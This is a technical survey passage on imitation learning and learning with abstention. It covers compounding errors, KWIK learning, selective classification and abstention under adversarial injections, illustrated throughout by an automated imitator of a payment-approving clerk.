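The idea is simplest when neither the clerk nor the candidates randomize. A candidate that would disagree with the clerk somewhere in more than a fraction $q$ of episodes matches all $n$ recorded episodes in full with probability at most $(1-q)^n\le e^{-qn}$. With a million candidates and 10,000 recorded episodes, there is less than a 1% chance that any candidate with $q$ above 0.185% survives this test. Outside that unlikely case, an imitator that follows a surviving candidate departs from the clerk in at most 0.185% of episodes. Even if each of those episodes costs the full 100, the expected extra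 cost is below 0.19 per episode. This argument avoids the classical derivation's second factor of $T$, which comes from turning an error rate per request into a chance of error per episode, because it bounds the chance per episode directly.

Foster and colleagues' theorem also allows candidates that give probabilities. The imitator adopts the candidate that gave the recorded actions the highest probability, which is what training with the usual logarithmic loss aims at. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected extra cost is at most

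$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates and $R$ is the most an episode can cost. For the same figures this is about 1.5. If an episode counts only as one success or failure, $R$ is 1 and the length of the episode drops out.

The conditions matter a good deal:

- The same rule must apply at every step. With a separate choice among a million rules for each of the 100 positions, the bound rises to about 111, more than an episode can cost. DAgger can still help here if errors are recoverable.
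- The clerk must be deterministic. If the clerk randomizes, the guarantee falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, and the bound is of order 4 in the example.
- The class must contain the clerk. If the best candidate errs on one request in a thousand, a term of order $RT\varepsilon$ comes back, which is the old 10.

In their experiments, Foster and colleagues met the last condition by using a neural network as the demonstrator and giving the imitator the same architecture. As episodes grew longer, the imitator's performance did not get worse on a simulated walker or an Atari game. It did get worse on a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complex demonstrator.

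They also proved that no interactive method can beat this bound for every class, even when errors are recoverable. Interaction does help in particular cases. For instance, if the demonstrator's first move is complicated and random but any mistake in it is easy to correct on the second move, DAgger can skip learning the first move and learn only the correction.

### Continuous actions and noisy demonstrators

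The argument about surviving candidates relies on exact agreement, which is possible when the choice is to approve or refuse, but a continuous action such as a steering angle will almost never match exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small deviations can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even when the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves.

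The proof uses two systems, each with a demonstrator that keeps it stable but would destabilize the other system. The imitator can't tell from the recorded data which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be poor imitation. Any smooth, deterministic imitator that copies the data well destabilizes one of the two systems.

More complicated imitators can escape this result, for example by committing to several actions at a time. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can, in general, keep errors from growing exponentially.

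Random slips by the demonstrator cause a different difficulty. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a demonstrator who follows a good policy but takes a random action with probability $\eta$ at each step. Copying this person, slips included, is no harder than before. But doing as well as the person would without slips can require a number of recorded episodes that grows as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$. For $T = 100$ steps, that factor is 2.7 if the clerk slips on 1% of requests, and about five billion at 20%. At 20%, hardly any recorded episode is free of slips, so the record barely covers the situations that a faultless clerk would reach. If the imitator can ask about situations it reaches itself, the number of episodes needed grows only as $T^2$.

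A language model's earlier answers are part of its later input, so its errors can lead to more errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this by having models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list and inserting wrong answers into the conversation history. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected.

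### Asking only about doubtful cases

DAgger queries the demonstrator about every situation the imitator reaches. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) bounds both the regret and the number of queries for a clerk whose answers are partly random. The margin of a request is the gap between the probabilities of the clerk's most likely and second most likely answers. If the clerk approves a certain kind of request 80% of the time and refuses it 20% of the time, its margin is 0.6.

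For single requests that don't depend on earlier decisions, the learner keeps all the models that fit the past answers well enough. It queries when these models differ so much on the new request that its preferred answer might be wrong. Over $n$ requests, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\text{regret}\lesssim\min_{\varepsilon}\Bigl\{\varepsilon\,m_\varepsilon+\frac{L}{\varepsilon}\Bigr\},\qquad \text{queries}\lesssim\min_{\varepsilon}\Bigl\{m_\varepsilon+\frac{L\,d_\varepsilon}{\varepsilon^2}\Bigr\}.$$

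Here $m_\varepsilon$ is the number of requests on which the clerk's margin is at most $\varepsilon$, and $L$ is the regret of the method that fits the models, which is about $\ln N$ for $N$ candidates. The eluder dimension $d_\varepsilon$ is roughly the length of the longest series of requests such that, for each request, some candidate nearly matches the truth on all the earlier ones but departs from it on that one.

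If the clerk's margin always exceeds 0.5 and there are a million candidates, the regret bound is about 28, whatever the number of requests. The bound on queries is about $55\,d_\varepsilon$, where $d_\varepsilon$ is the eluder dimension. This is 550 queries if the dimension is 10, but the dimension can be as high as 999,999, which would put the bound above the million requests. Sekhari and colleagues prove that some dependence on the eluder dimension is unavoidable.

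In this protocol the learner acts first and asks afterwards, so a query doesn't prevent an error. However, the proof shows that, with high probability, the learner asks about every request it gets wrong. If asking handed the decision to the clerk, as it does in the office, the imitator's own decisions would all match the clerk's more likely choice.

For episodes, Sekhari and colleagues add up these quantities over the steps. Let $m_{\varepsilon,h}$ be the number of episodes in which the demonstrator's preferred policy would reach a low-margin situation at step $h$, and let $L_h$ and $d_h$ be the earlier quantities for that step. Then

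$$\text{regret}\lesssim\min_{\varepsilon}\Bigl\{T\sum_{h=1}^{T}m_{\varepsilon,h}+\frac{T}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{h=1}^{T}L_h\Bigr\},$$

and the bound on queries is the same with $L_h d_h$ in place of $L_h$. A driver needs to be sure of the right action only on the roads a good driver would end up on, and may be unsure in a skid that only the imitator would cause.

The drawback is that the regret bound has a large constant. With 100 steps, a million candidates for each step and margins above 0.5, the bound is about 550,000. Over 10,000 episodes, that allows 55 errors in every 100 requests, too many for a useful guarantee. Over a million episodes, it allows 0.55. In a test on balancing a simulated pole, the algorithm matched methods that always ask while making far fewer queries.

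### Episodes that restart

In the kart game, a kart that falls off the track reappears in the middle of it. All the theorems in this section rely on similar restarts. Cohen and colleagues, whose own imitator works without restarts, point out that earlier formal work on imitation studied only environments that restart. They compare a driver who gets a new car after every crash with one who has a single car. They also give the example of a sales representative, who can't restart a relationship with a client. An accurate simulation could supply the restarts, but they doubt that anyone could simulate the varied needs of real clients. *NeoRL* (2024) notes that resets also keep a learner near its starting point and out of bad situations, and that in the real world they usually need manual work.

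If the office's million requests form one continuing deployment, $T$ is a million. The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is then below the trivial limit of a million errors only if $\varepsilon$ is under one in a million. In the bound of Foster and colleagues, $n$ counts complete episodes, so keeping the extra cost below 1% of the maximum would require records of more than 15,000 deployments, each a million requests long. DAgger would have to run whole deployments repeatedly from the same start. Recoverability is also doubtful, since a fraudster who has found a weakness will still know about it after the clerk takes over.

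Dividing the deployment into monthly episodes doesn't solve this. Sekhari and colleagues let an adversary choose how each episode starts, so February can begin with whatever January left behind. But they measure regret by comparing the imitator with the demonstrator separately in each episode, from the same starting point. If the imitator empties the company's bank account in January, it is compared in February with a clerk who also starts with an empty account, so its regret for February can be zero.

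## Learners that must say "I don't know" instead of erring

If an imitator never made an error, it wouldn't matter which payments were large or how suppliers responded to mistakes. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined a kind of learning, usually called KWIK, that comes close to never making an error. A KWIK learner may reply "I don't know" to any request, and the theorems limit how often it does so.

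### The rules

The learner starts with a model class $H$, an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The environment picks the true function $h^*$ from the class, and then each round runs as follows:

1. The environment picks any input $x$ it likes.
2. The learner either gives an answer $\hat y$ or says "I don't know".
3. If it answers, it must satisfy $|\hat y-h^*(x)|\le\varepsilon$. A single worse answer makes the whole run a failure.
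4. If it says "I don't know", it sees the right answer, or a noisy observation of it.

An algorithm meets the definition if a run fails with probability at most $\delta$ and the number of "I don't know" replies never exceeds a cap $B(\varepsilon,\delta)$, whatever inputs the environment picks. Ideally the cap grows only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the parameters that describe the class.

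This model fits the office better than the mistake-bound model. Each "I don't know" is a query to the clerk, who doesn't have to review anything else. The inputs may also depend on the imitator's own earlier decisions, so the guarantee covers one long deployment without restarts.

Li and colleagues designed KWIK for exploration. In one of their examples, a program looks for the lowest-cost of three routes. It tries a route that costs 13, fits an estimate that puts both of the others at 14, and never discovers that one of them costs 12. A program that tracked which costs its data determined would detect that the cost of one stretch was still undetermined, and would try that stretch. In the office, the imitator should instead leave the unknown case to the clerk.

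### One invoice at a time

The basic KWIK method, the enumeration algorithm, queries whenever the surviving candidates disagree. With $N$ candidates, one of them perfect, the imitator never errs and makes at most $N-1$ queries.

With a million cut-offs in whole cents, simply sorting the requests can force all 999,999 queries, against 19 errors under halving. Suppose the clerk's true cut-off is $10,000 and the requests arrive in order of size, starting at one cent:

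- On the request for $0.01, only the candidate with a cut-off of $0.01 would refuse. The imitator queries, the clerk approves, and that candidate goes.
- On the request for $0.02, only the candidate with a cut-off of $0.02 would refuse, and the same happens again.
- This continues up to $9,999.99, when the last wrong candidate goes.

The imitator decides only one of the million requests itself. Halving would err at most once on the same sequence, since the majority is right until only two candidates remain. But an imitator that has to be certain can't follow a majority, however large. If the amounts were drawn independently, enumeration would need at most about 28 queries on average, which is also the limit on errors when risk scores are drawn independently.

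Some classes that are easy to learn when errors are allowed are very hard to learn without them. Suppose the clerk approves a request only if it passes certain checks, and the imitator knows 40 possible checks but not which of them count. An imitator that refuses requests when in doubt can learn the rule with at most 41 errors. A KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{20}$ queries (about a million), because a refusal gives little information about which check failed.

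Numerical answers can be much more informative. If the clerk calculates a fee as a fixed weighted sum of ten figures on the invoice, a KWIK learner needs at most ten queries, even though infinitely many weightings are possible. It answers whenever the new invoice's figures are a linear combination of those on earlier invoices, and queries otherwise.

Computation is a separate problem because storing all the surviving candidates can take exponential memory, although some classes allow a shortcut (Balsubramani, 2015, *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*).

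### Buying fewer queries with a few errors

Allowing even one error reduces the number of abstentions enormously. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, showed that a learner allowed $k$ errors needs at most

$$(k+1)\,N^{1/(k+1)}$$

abstentions. For $k=1$ and a million candidates, their learner counts how many survivors are in the minority on each request. If there are at least 1,000, it abstains, and otherwise it follows the majority. Each abstention eliminates at least 1,000 candidates, so there are at most 1,000 abstentions before the first error. The error leaves fewer than 1,000 survivors, and enumeration can finish with fewer than 1,000 further abstentions. The total is at most 2,000. With two errors allowed, the formula gives 300.

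The problem resembles the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, given only a few eggs. A broken egg corresponds to an error. With one egg, the only safe method is to try every floor from the bottom up, just as enumeration had to go through the invoices cent by cent.

The exact trade-off between errors and abstentions depends on the class. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) adds abstention to the tree that defines the Littlestone dimension. If the learner answers at a fork, the adversary declares the answer wrong, which uses up one permitted error. If the learner abstains, the adversary reveals an answer it fixed beforehand for that fork. The extended Littlestone dimension for $k$ errors is the largest $m$ for which some tree forces at least $m$ errors and abstentions in total on every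 path with at most $k$ errors. The best deterministic learner computes the maximum number of errors and abstentions that could follow if it approved, refused or abstained, and picks the option with the smallest maximum.

For $N$ cut-offs, this dimension is the largest $t$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom{t}{i}\le N .$$

A million cut-offs give the following numbers:

| Errors allowed | General cap on abstentions | Exact worst case for cut-offs, errors and abstentions together |
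|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |
| 19 | 39 | 19 |

For other classes, the trade-off between errors and abstentions is abrupt. Suppose the clerk refuses at most five suppliers out of an unlimited number. An imitator allowed five errors never needs to abstain, because it can approve everyone except the suppliers it has already seen refused. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that if it is allowed only four errors, no finite number of abstentions is enough.

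These results require more feedback than KWIK does, because they assume the learner sees the right answer in every round. Without that feedback, an office imitator allowed one error could approve a bad invoice, learn nothing from it, and approve the same invoice every day for years. Except in the row for zero errors, the table's numbers apply only if the clerk reviews every decision the imitator makes.

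The kind of error matters too. Sayedi and colleagues give a fast algorithm for learning rules that refuse a request if it shows any warning sign on a list. Suppose there are 40 possible signs, and the imitator must learn which ones the clerk cares about. It refuses a request that shows a sign already known to matter to the clerk, and approves one whose signs are all known to be harmless. Otherwise, it queries the clerk if exactly one sign is undecided and refuses if two or more are. It makes at most 20 errors, and errors and queries together never exceed 40. In every error, it refuses a payment that the clerk would have approved. The supplier will probably complain, which gives the clerk a chance to correct the error.

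### Exceptions to the rule

KWIK's guarantee of accurate answers depends on realizability. Suppose the clerk also refuses any invoice dated on a Sunday, but every candidate rule uses only the amount. The remaining candidates may all approve $50, so the imitator pays a Sunday invoice for $50 without asking. Enumeration can detect that the class is wrong only if a query eliminates the last candidate, and it doesn't query when the remaining candidates agree.

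Zhang and Chaudhuri study a clerk who departs from the best candidate on at most $l$ possible requests. They prove that an imitator allowed fewer than $l$ errors may have to abstain without limit, even if the class contains only one candidate. For example, when $l=1$, the imitator must never err. If the only candidate approves everything and the clerk makes one unknown exception, any new request could be the exception. The imitator therefore has to abstain on every new request until the exception appears, which may never happen.

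When $k$ is at least $l$, they cap errors and abstentions together at

$$e\,(k+1)\,N^{1/(k+1-l)} .$$

With a million candidates and ten exceptions, this bound is about 3,500 if the imitator may make 12 errors and about 435 if it may make 15. If it may make only ten, the bound is about 30 million, which is useless for a million requests.

### A clerk who isn't consistent

If the clerk approves a certain kind of request 70% of the time, the imitator has to learn that probability rather than a single right answer, and the clerk's decisions are only noisy evidence about it. A KWIK learner for this case must report a probability within $\varepsilon$ of the true one.

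The simplest version is estimating the bias of a coin. The learner says "I don't know" on the first

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

tosses, and from then on reports the share of heads it saw. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, that is 1,060 tosses. If the requests fall into 100 kinds, each with its own approval probability, the imitator can run one such learner for each kind. To keep the total failure probability at 1%, it needs about 198,000 queries. With 1,000 kinds it would need 2.4 million, more than the number of requests.

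Noise also makes it harder to eliminate candidates. When two deterministic candidates disagree, one query is enough to tell which is wrong. For probabilistic candidates, Li and colleagues add up each candidate's squared prediction errors on the requests where the two differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Their proof allows up to about 18,000 queries before the worse candidate is eliminated, again with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$. For $N$ candidates, the limit on queries is of order $(N/\varepsilon^2)\ln(N/\delta)$, or about seven billion for a million candidates, ignoring constants.

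The guarantee is also weaker than before. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an estimate of 5% counts as accurate even if the clerk never approves payments to a certain country. An imitator that acts at random according to its estimates could then approve one such payment in 20 without violating the guarantee. Over a million requests, this error allows 50,000 expected departures from what the clerk would have done. Reducing that to one would require $\varepsilon$ to be one in a million, and estimating even one probability that precisely takes about 2.6 trillion observations.

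Li and colleagues left open what to do when the true function is outside the class of candidates. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) let even the best candidate differ somewhat from the truth. The learner then no longer has to be as accurate as one likes, since more data can't remove an error that all the candidates share. They showed that an efficient learner of this kind still leads to an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but learning could be substantially slower than under the standard definition, even on simple problems.

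### Learning from demonstrations

Researchers soon applied KWIK to learning from a demonstrator, but without its ban on errors. *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010) studies a learner that acts for a whole episode. If the demonstrator could have done better, the demonstrator then shows its own attempt from the same starting point. The learner also sees rewards. It builds a model of how the environment works, plans with that model, and may end up better than the demonstrator.

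Their theorem caps the number of useful demonstrations. In each episode, at least one of the following is likely:

- The learner reaches a situation that its model predicts badly, and learns from it.
- The learner does nearly as well as the demonstrator.
- The demonstration passes through a situation that the model predicts badly, and the learner learns from that.

Since the model can be wrong only a limited number of times, the number of useful demonstrations is also limited. The theorem covers environments that a KWIK learner can model, as well as many that are easy only when errors are allowed. For example, a learner facing a combination lock with $n$ two-way switches might have to try all $2^n$ settings on its own, but a demonstrator can show it the right one.

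Walsh and colleagues get this result by replacing every "I don't know" with an arbitrary guess. The learner therefore acts on its guesses, and the demonstrator corrects it only after the episode. That is acceptable for a lock but not for an irreversible payment.

*Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, brings back "I don't know" to save the demonstrator's time. Where the learner is uncertain, it assumes the best possible reward and explores. It also reports its predicted performance, and the demonstrator steps in only if that is clearly worse than the demonstrator's own result. In a simulated block-stacking task, the learner needed demonstrations only to learn when each action was possible, and it learned by itself how often the actions failed. For an imitator built for safety, the demonstrator would instead need to take over wherever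 the learner is uncertain.

### From research agendas to benchmarks

That arrangement appeared in AI safety research in 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda, called for systems that recognize when they are performing badly in new conditions and then act conservatively or ask a human. Its example is a cleaning robot that learned to use harsh materials on factory floors and could do a lot of harm by using them in an office. In the same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, included a similar problem, "inductive ambiguity identification", in its machine learning agenda. The aim was a system that notices when its training data don't determine the right answer.

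jessicat (2016), in *Reliable prediction*, proposed KWIK specifically for predicting human answers when a single wrong prediction could be catastrophic. In the example there, a learner consults 100 predictors. If all those with a good record give probabilities within $\varepsilon$ of each other, it answers. Otherwise it asks the human and updates the records. The proposal also named the main obstacle, which is that KWIK guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small finite set of predictors or a class of linear ones. A modern neural network is far more complicated than either.

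Later work mostly relaxed the ban on errors. In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) gave each abstention a fixed loss $c$ and each error a loss of at most 1. With $K$ candidate strategies that each decide when to abstain and what to answer, the learner's regret over $T$ requests is at most $\sqrt{2(c^2+1)T\ln K}$. For a million requests, a million strategies and $c=0.1$, that is about 5,283. But their learner sees the right answer only when it doesn't abstain, the reverse of what happens in the office.

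For language models, researchers now usually measure abstention on benchmarks instead of proving a cap. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues that covers 20 datasets. In two pairs of models with and without reasoning training, the training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. The reasoning models tended to use the extra text to invent information the question had left out. A benchmark score gives no limit on errors for inputs outside the test.

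The theory has moved away from entirely adversarial inputs. Montasser (2026) notes in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* that abstention doesn't make even intervals on a line learnable when all inputs are adversarial. Montasser instead assumes that some inputs are independent draws from one distribution and an opponent inserts the rest, and counts abstentions only on the independent draws.

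## Abstaining on unfamiliar or tampered inputs

Montasser's setting, which mixes independent and inserted inputs, connects online learning to an older field called selective prediction. There, a system may abstain, and researchers measure how often it answers and how often its answers are wrong.

### Abstaining when the odds are poor

The oldest rule assumes that the imitator knows the relevant probabilities. C. K. Chow studied it in papers from 1957 and 1970, beginning with character recognition. Chow's rule is to abstain whenever the chance that the imitator's best answer is wrong exceeds the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule has a lower expected cost. For example, if a wrong decision costs $100 and the clerk's time costs $5 per request, the imitator should ask the clerk whenever its chance of error is above 5%.

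A real imitator can only estimate the probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In the office, the imitator might need to be 99% sure before it approves a request but only 90% sure before it refuses one. Separate thresholds don't help with an invoice unlike any in the record, because the imitator's estimate may be 99.9% and still be wrong.

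### Answering only where the candidates agree

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyses a method that needs no probabilities. Developers record the clerk's decisions on $m$ independently drawn requests, and the imitator keeps every candidate that matches all of them. It answers a new request if these candidates agree and abstains otherwise. The requests on which the candidates disagree form the disagreement region. The method is the enumeration algorithm from KWIK learning, except that learning stops when the record ends.

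Suppose the clerk refuses every request at or above a cut-off amount. If the highest approved amount on record is $4,980 and the lowest refused amount is $5,010, the disagreement region is everything between them. After 10,000 recorded decisions, a new request from the same source falls in this region with probability at most 2 in 10,001, so the imitator answers at least 99.98% of requests on average.

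If the clerk is one of the candidates, the imitator never errs. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other error-free method can have higher coverage, which is the share of new requests answered. But coverage can be low for some sets of candidates. Suppose 999,999 candidates each refuse a different supplier, one more approves everybody, and the clerk in fact approves everybody. The imitator must abstain on every supplier missing from the record. If all suppliers send requests equally often, it still abstains on about 37% of new requests after a million recorded decisions.

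Infinite classes can be even worse. For rules that compare a weighted sum of the invoice's figures with a limit, El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a distribution of requests that forces any error-free learner to abstain on everything. But coverage approaches 100% if the figures follow a mixture of normal distributions. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) show in *Agnostic Selective Classification* that even when no candidate is perfect, a learner can match the best candidate's performance if it is allowed to abstain in a region that shrinks as data accumulate. Their exact strategy is too hard to compute, so they approximate it.

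### When new requests differ from the record

The imitator answers only when all its remaining candidate rules agree, and the clerk's true rule is one of them, so its answers stay correct when business changes. But it may answer a smaller share of requests itself. If a new supplier bills exactly $5,000 every week, all of its invoices fall in the disagreement region above, and an imitator that has stopped learning asks the clerk about every one.

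A method that tolerates a few errors has a bigger problem, because errors that are rare in the recorded data can become common later. An imitator that errs on one recorded type of request in a thousand can err on every future request if a fraudster finds an invoice that it wrongly approves and sends it repeatedly. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that the same thing can happen without an adversary. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may repeatedly miss the signs of COVID-19.

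They deal with this by letting the learner see a whole batch of new requests, without the clerk's decisions, before it chooses which ones to answer. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Pick a candidate $h$ that matches every recorded decision.
2. Look for another candidate that also matches the whole record but disagrees with $h$ on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, not counting requests already set aside.
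3. If there is one, set aside every request on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, follow $h$ on the remaining requests and abstain on those set aside.

The clerk's true rule also matches the record. If $h$ were wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, step 2 could pick the true rule, and the search would continue. So when the search ends, $h$ is wrong on at most that fraction. If a fraudster sends 50,000 copies of an invoice that $h$ misjudges, the copies make the disagreement large, and Rejectron sets them aside. It rarely sets aside ordinary requests, because it never rejects anything in the record.

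For a class of VC dimension $d$, with $n$ recorded decisions and a batch of $n$ requests, the guarantee is

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of errors in the batch and the share of ordinary requests that Rejectron would set aside are both at most $\varepsilon$. This holds even if the adversary replaces any part of the batch after examining $h$. With $d=10$, $n=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, $\varepsilon$ is about 2%, which allows 20,000 errors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in general, no algorithm can keep the sum of the error and rejection rates below order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

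The guarantee weakens quickly if the clerk isn't one of the candidates. When the best candidate differs from the clerk on a fraction $\eta$ of requests, no learner can in general keep errors and rejections below the order of $\sqrt\eta$. If $\eta$ is 1%, this limit is about 10%, ignoring constants.

An office that pays its invoices in a nightly batch could use this method. An office that must answer each request as it arrives could use it only to check its decisions afterwards, when it has already paid out some of the money.

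### Requests injected into a clean stream

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, removed the need for a batch. At the start, an adversary chooses a distribution of clean requests and a rule for the clerk from the class. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The adversary decides whether to inject a request, before seeing what the clean distribution would produce.
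2. If it injects, it may send any request at all. Otherwise the request is a fresh, independent draw from the clean distribution.
3. The imitator approves, refuses or abstains. Nobody tells it where the request came from.
4. The imitator sees the clerk's decision, which follows the clerk's true rule even for injected requests.

The model keeps two counts. Write $\hat y_t$ for the imitator's output, with $\bot$ for an abstention, $y_t$ for the clerk's decision, and $q_t=1$ for an injected request and $0$ for a clean one. Then

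$$\text{errors}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[\hat y_t\notin\{y_t,\bot\}],\qquad \text{false abstentions}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[q_t=0,\ \hat y_t=\bot].$$

Errors count on every request, but abstentions count only on clean requests, which are those the adversary did not inject. The adversary may inject any number of requests, and the imitator may abstain on all of them without penalty.

For cut-offs, the imitator can abstain in the disagreement region. It then never errs, and it averages at most about 28 false abstentions in a million requests. Injected requests can't raise that number, because the clerk's true decision on each one can only shrink the region. In the KWIK setting, the imitator had to make 999,999 queries when invoices were sorted cent by cent. If a fraudster injected those invoices here, none of those queries would count as false abstentions.

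This imitator abstains too often to be useful when the rules are slightly richer. Suppose the clerk refuses amounts in at most two bands, and the record shows only one. Any new amount between two approved ones might lie in a narrow second band, so the imitator abstains on almost everything. Goel and colleagues suggest approving an amount if the nearest recorded amounts on both sides were approved, refusing it if both were refused, and abstaining otherwise. Each error reveals a new band or a gap inside a known one, so the imitator makes at most two errors with two bands, and the number of false abstentions grows only logarithmically with the number of requests.

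### An algorithm for a known clean distribution

Goel and colleagues extend this idea to every class of finite VC dimension $d$ by measuring how much the surviving candidates could still disagree about clean requests. Let $\rho_k(V)$ be the probability that the set $V$ of surviving candidates shatters $k$ clean requests, meaning that it contains a candidate for every pattern of approvals and refusals on them. For $k=1$, this is the chance that a clean request falls in the disagreement region. Their learner works with one value of $k$ at a time. Over $T$ requests, it makes on average at most $d^2\ln T$ errors and $6d$ false abstentions. For $d=10$ and a million requests, that is about 1,400 errors and 60 false abstentions.

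They conjectured that the number of errors need only grow in proportion to $d$. In November 2026, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, proved it by combining all the values of $k$ in one number, the potential

$$\Theta(V)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V).$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how readily the imitator abstains. For each request, the imitator does the following:

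1. Split the survivors into those that would approve the request and those that would refuse it.
2. Compute the potential of each group.
3. If both exceed three quarters of $\Theta(V)$, abstain.
4. Otherwise, follow the group with the larger potential.
5. If the answer was wrong, discard the group that gave it.

For cut-offs, the potential is $1+\beta p$, where $p$ is the chance that a clean request falls in the disagreement region. Suppose $\beta$ is a million and the region runs from $4,000 to $6,000 and contains 10% of clean requests, so the potential is 100,001. A request for $5,500 arrives, with 8% of clean requests in the part of the region below it and 2% in the part above. The candidates that would refuse it have a potential of 80,001 and those that would approve it have 20,001, so the imitator refuses. If refusing is wrong, the region shrinks to the upper 2%. The imitator abstains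 only when $p$ is below one in a million.

The bound on errors follows the same pattern as halving. Each error leaves at most three quarters of the potential, which starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$ and can't fall below 1 while the clerk's true rule survives. So

$$\text{errors}\le\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)} .$$

To bound false abstentions, suppose both groups keep more than three quarters of the potential. Their potentials then sum to more than one and a half times the original, so the sets of clean requests that both groups shatter must account for more than half of the original. $V$ still shatters any such set after we add the new request to it, and the enlarged set carries an extra factor of $\beta$ in the potential. Averaged over clean requests, the overlap is therefore at most $\Theta(V)/\beta$, and the chance that it exceeds half of $\Theta(V)$ is at most $2/\beta$. Over $T$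 requests, the imitator makes at most $2T/\beta$ false abstentions on average.

Choosing $\beta=T$ gives on the order of $d\ln T$ errors. For $d=10$ and a million requests, $d\ln T$ is about 138, and the full bound is 480 errors and two false abstentions. A more cautious office could choose $\beta=100$, for at most 160 errors and 20,000 false abstentions, or $\beta=10$, for at most 83 errors and 200,000 false abstentions. Errors are hard to reduce this way because lowering $\beta$ shrinks the error bound only logarithmically, while the bound on false abstentions grows in proportion to $1/\beta$.

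The learner must also know the clean distribution extremely well. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, note that the obvious way to estimate the necessary probabilities requires a number of samples that grows like $T$ to a power proportional to $d$. Computing time also generally grows exponentially with $d$.

### When the clean distribution is unknown

An office has a history of requests but doesn't know which of them were clean. Edelman and Goel proved in February 2026 that not knowing this leads to error of order $\sqrt T$, even for a class of VC dimension 1.

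Their proof can be restated in terms of suppliers. Suppose the clerk refuses one chain of companies: a parent, one of its subsidiaries, one of that subsidiary's subsidiaries, and so on. The million requests arrive in 1,000 blocks of 1,000. The requests in each block come at random from the 1,000 subsidiaries of the last refused company, and the clerk refuses exactly one of those subsidiaries. One block comes from the clean distribution, the adversary injects all the others, and nothing in the requests shows which block is clean.

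If the imitator approves everyone until it meets the refused subsidiary, it errs in about 63% of the blocks. If it abstains on a whole block, it has a one in a thousand chance of making 1,000 false abstentions, which averages to one per block. Either way, the total number of errors or false abstentions over all the blocks is on the order of 1,000.

Goel and colleagues already had an algorithm for classes of VC dimension 1 that comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, February 2026) gave the first algorithm for every class of finite VC dimension. The algorithm builds many learners from different selections of past requests, at least one of which contains only clean requests, and combines their answers. Errors and false abstentions can both grow as slowly as $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithms. But the bound on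 false abstentions also has a factor of $d^2$, so for $d=10$ it exceeds the million requests.

In November, Blanchard and colleagues reduced the balanced rate to $\sqrt{dT}$. Their algorithm keeps the three-quarters test but computes the potential from the history. It looks for sets of past requests where, if the clerk's decisions on the set were unknown and all the others known, any pattern of decisions on the set would still be possible. It adds up weights for these sets without dividing by the size of the history, so an adversary can't dilute them by injecting copies of one request. Such copies could push the share of these sets near zero, so the share would fail as an estimate of the clean probabilities.

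For $d=10$ and a million requests, $\sqrt{dT}$ is about 3,162, compared with 138 for $d\ln T$ when the distribution is known. These figures omit constant factors, which matter a good deal here. The explicit upper bound on errors is about 21,500, and the constant for false abstentions is unspecified. The matching lower bound on errors and false abstentions together is $\sqrt{dT}/1024$, or about three. The bounds therefore show how the total grows with $T$ and $d$, but leave a wide range for its size in an office with a million requests.

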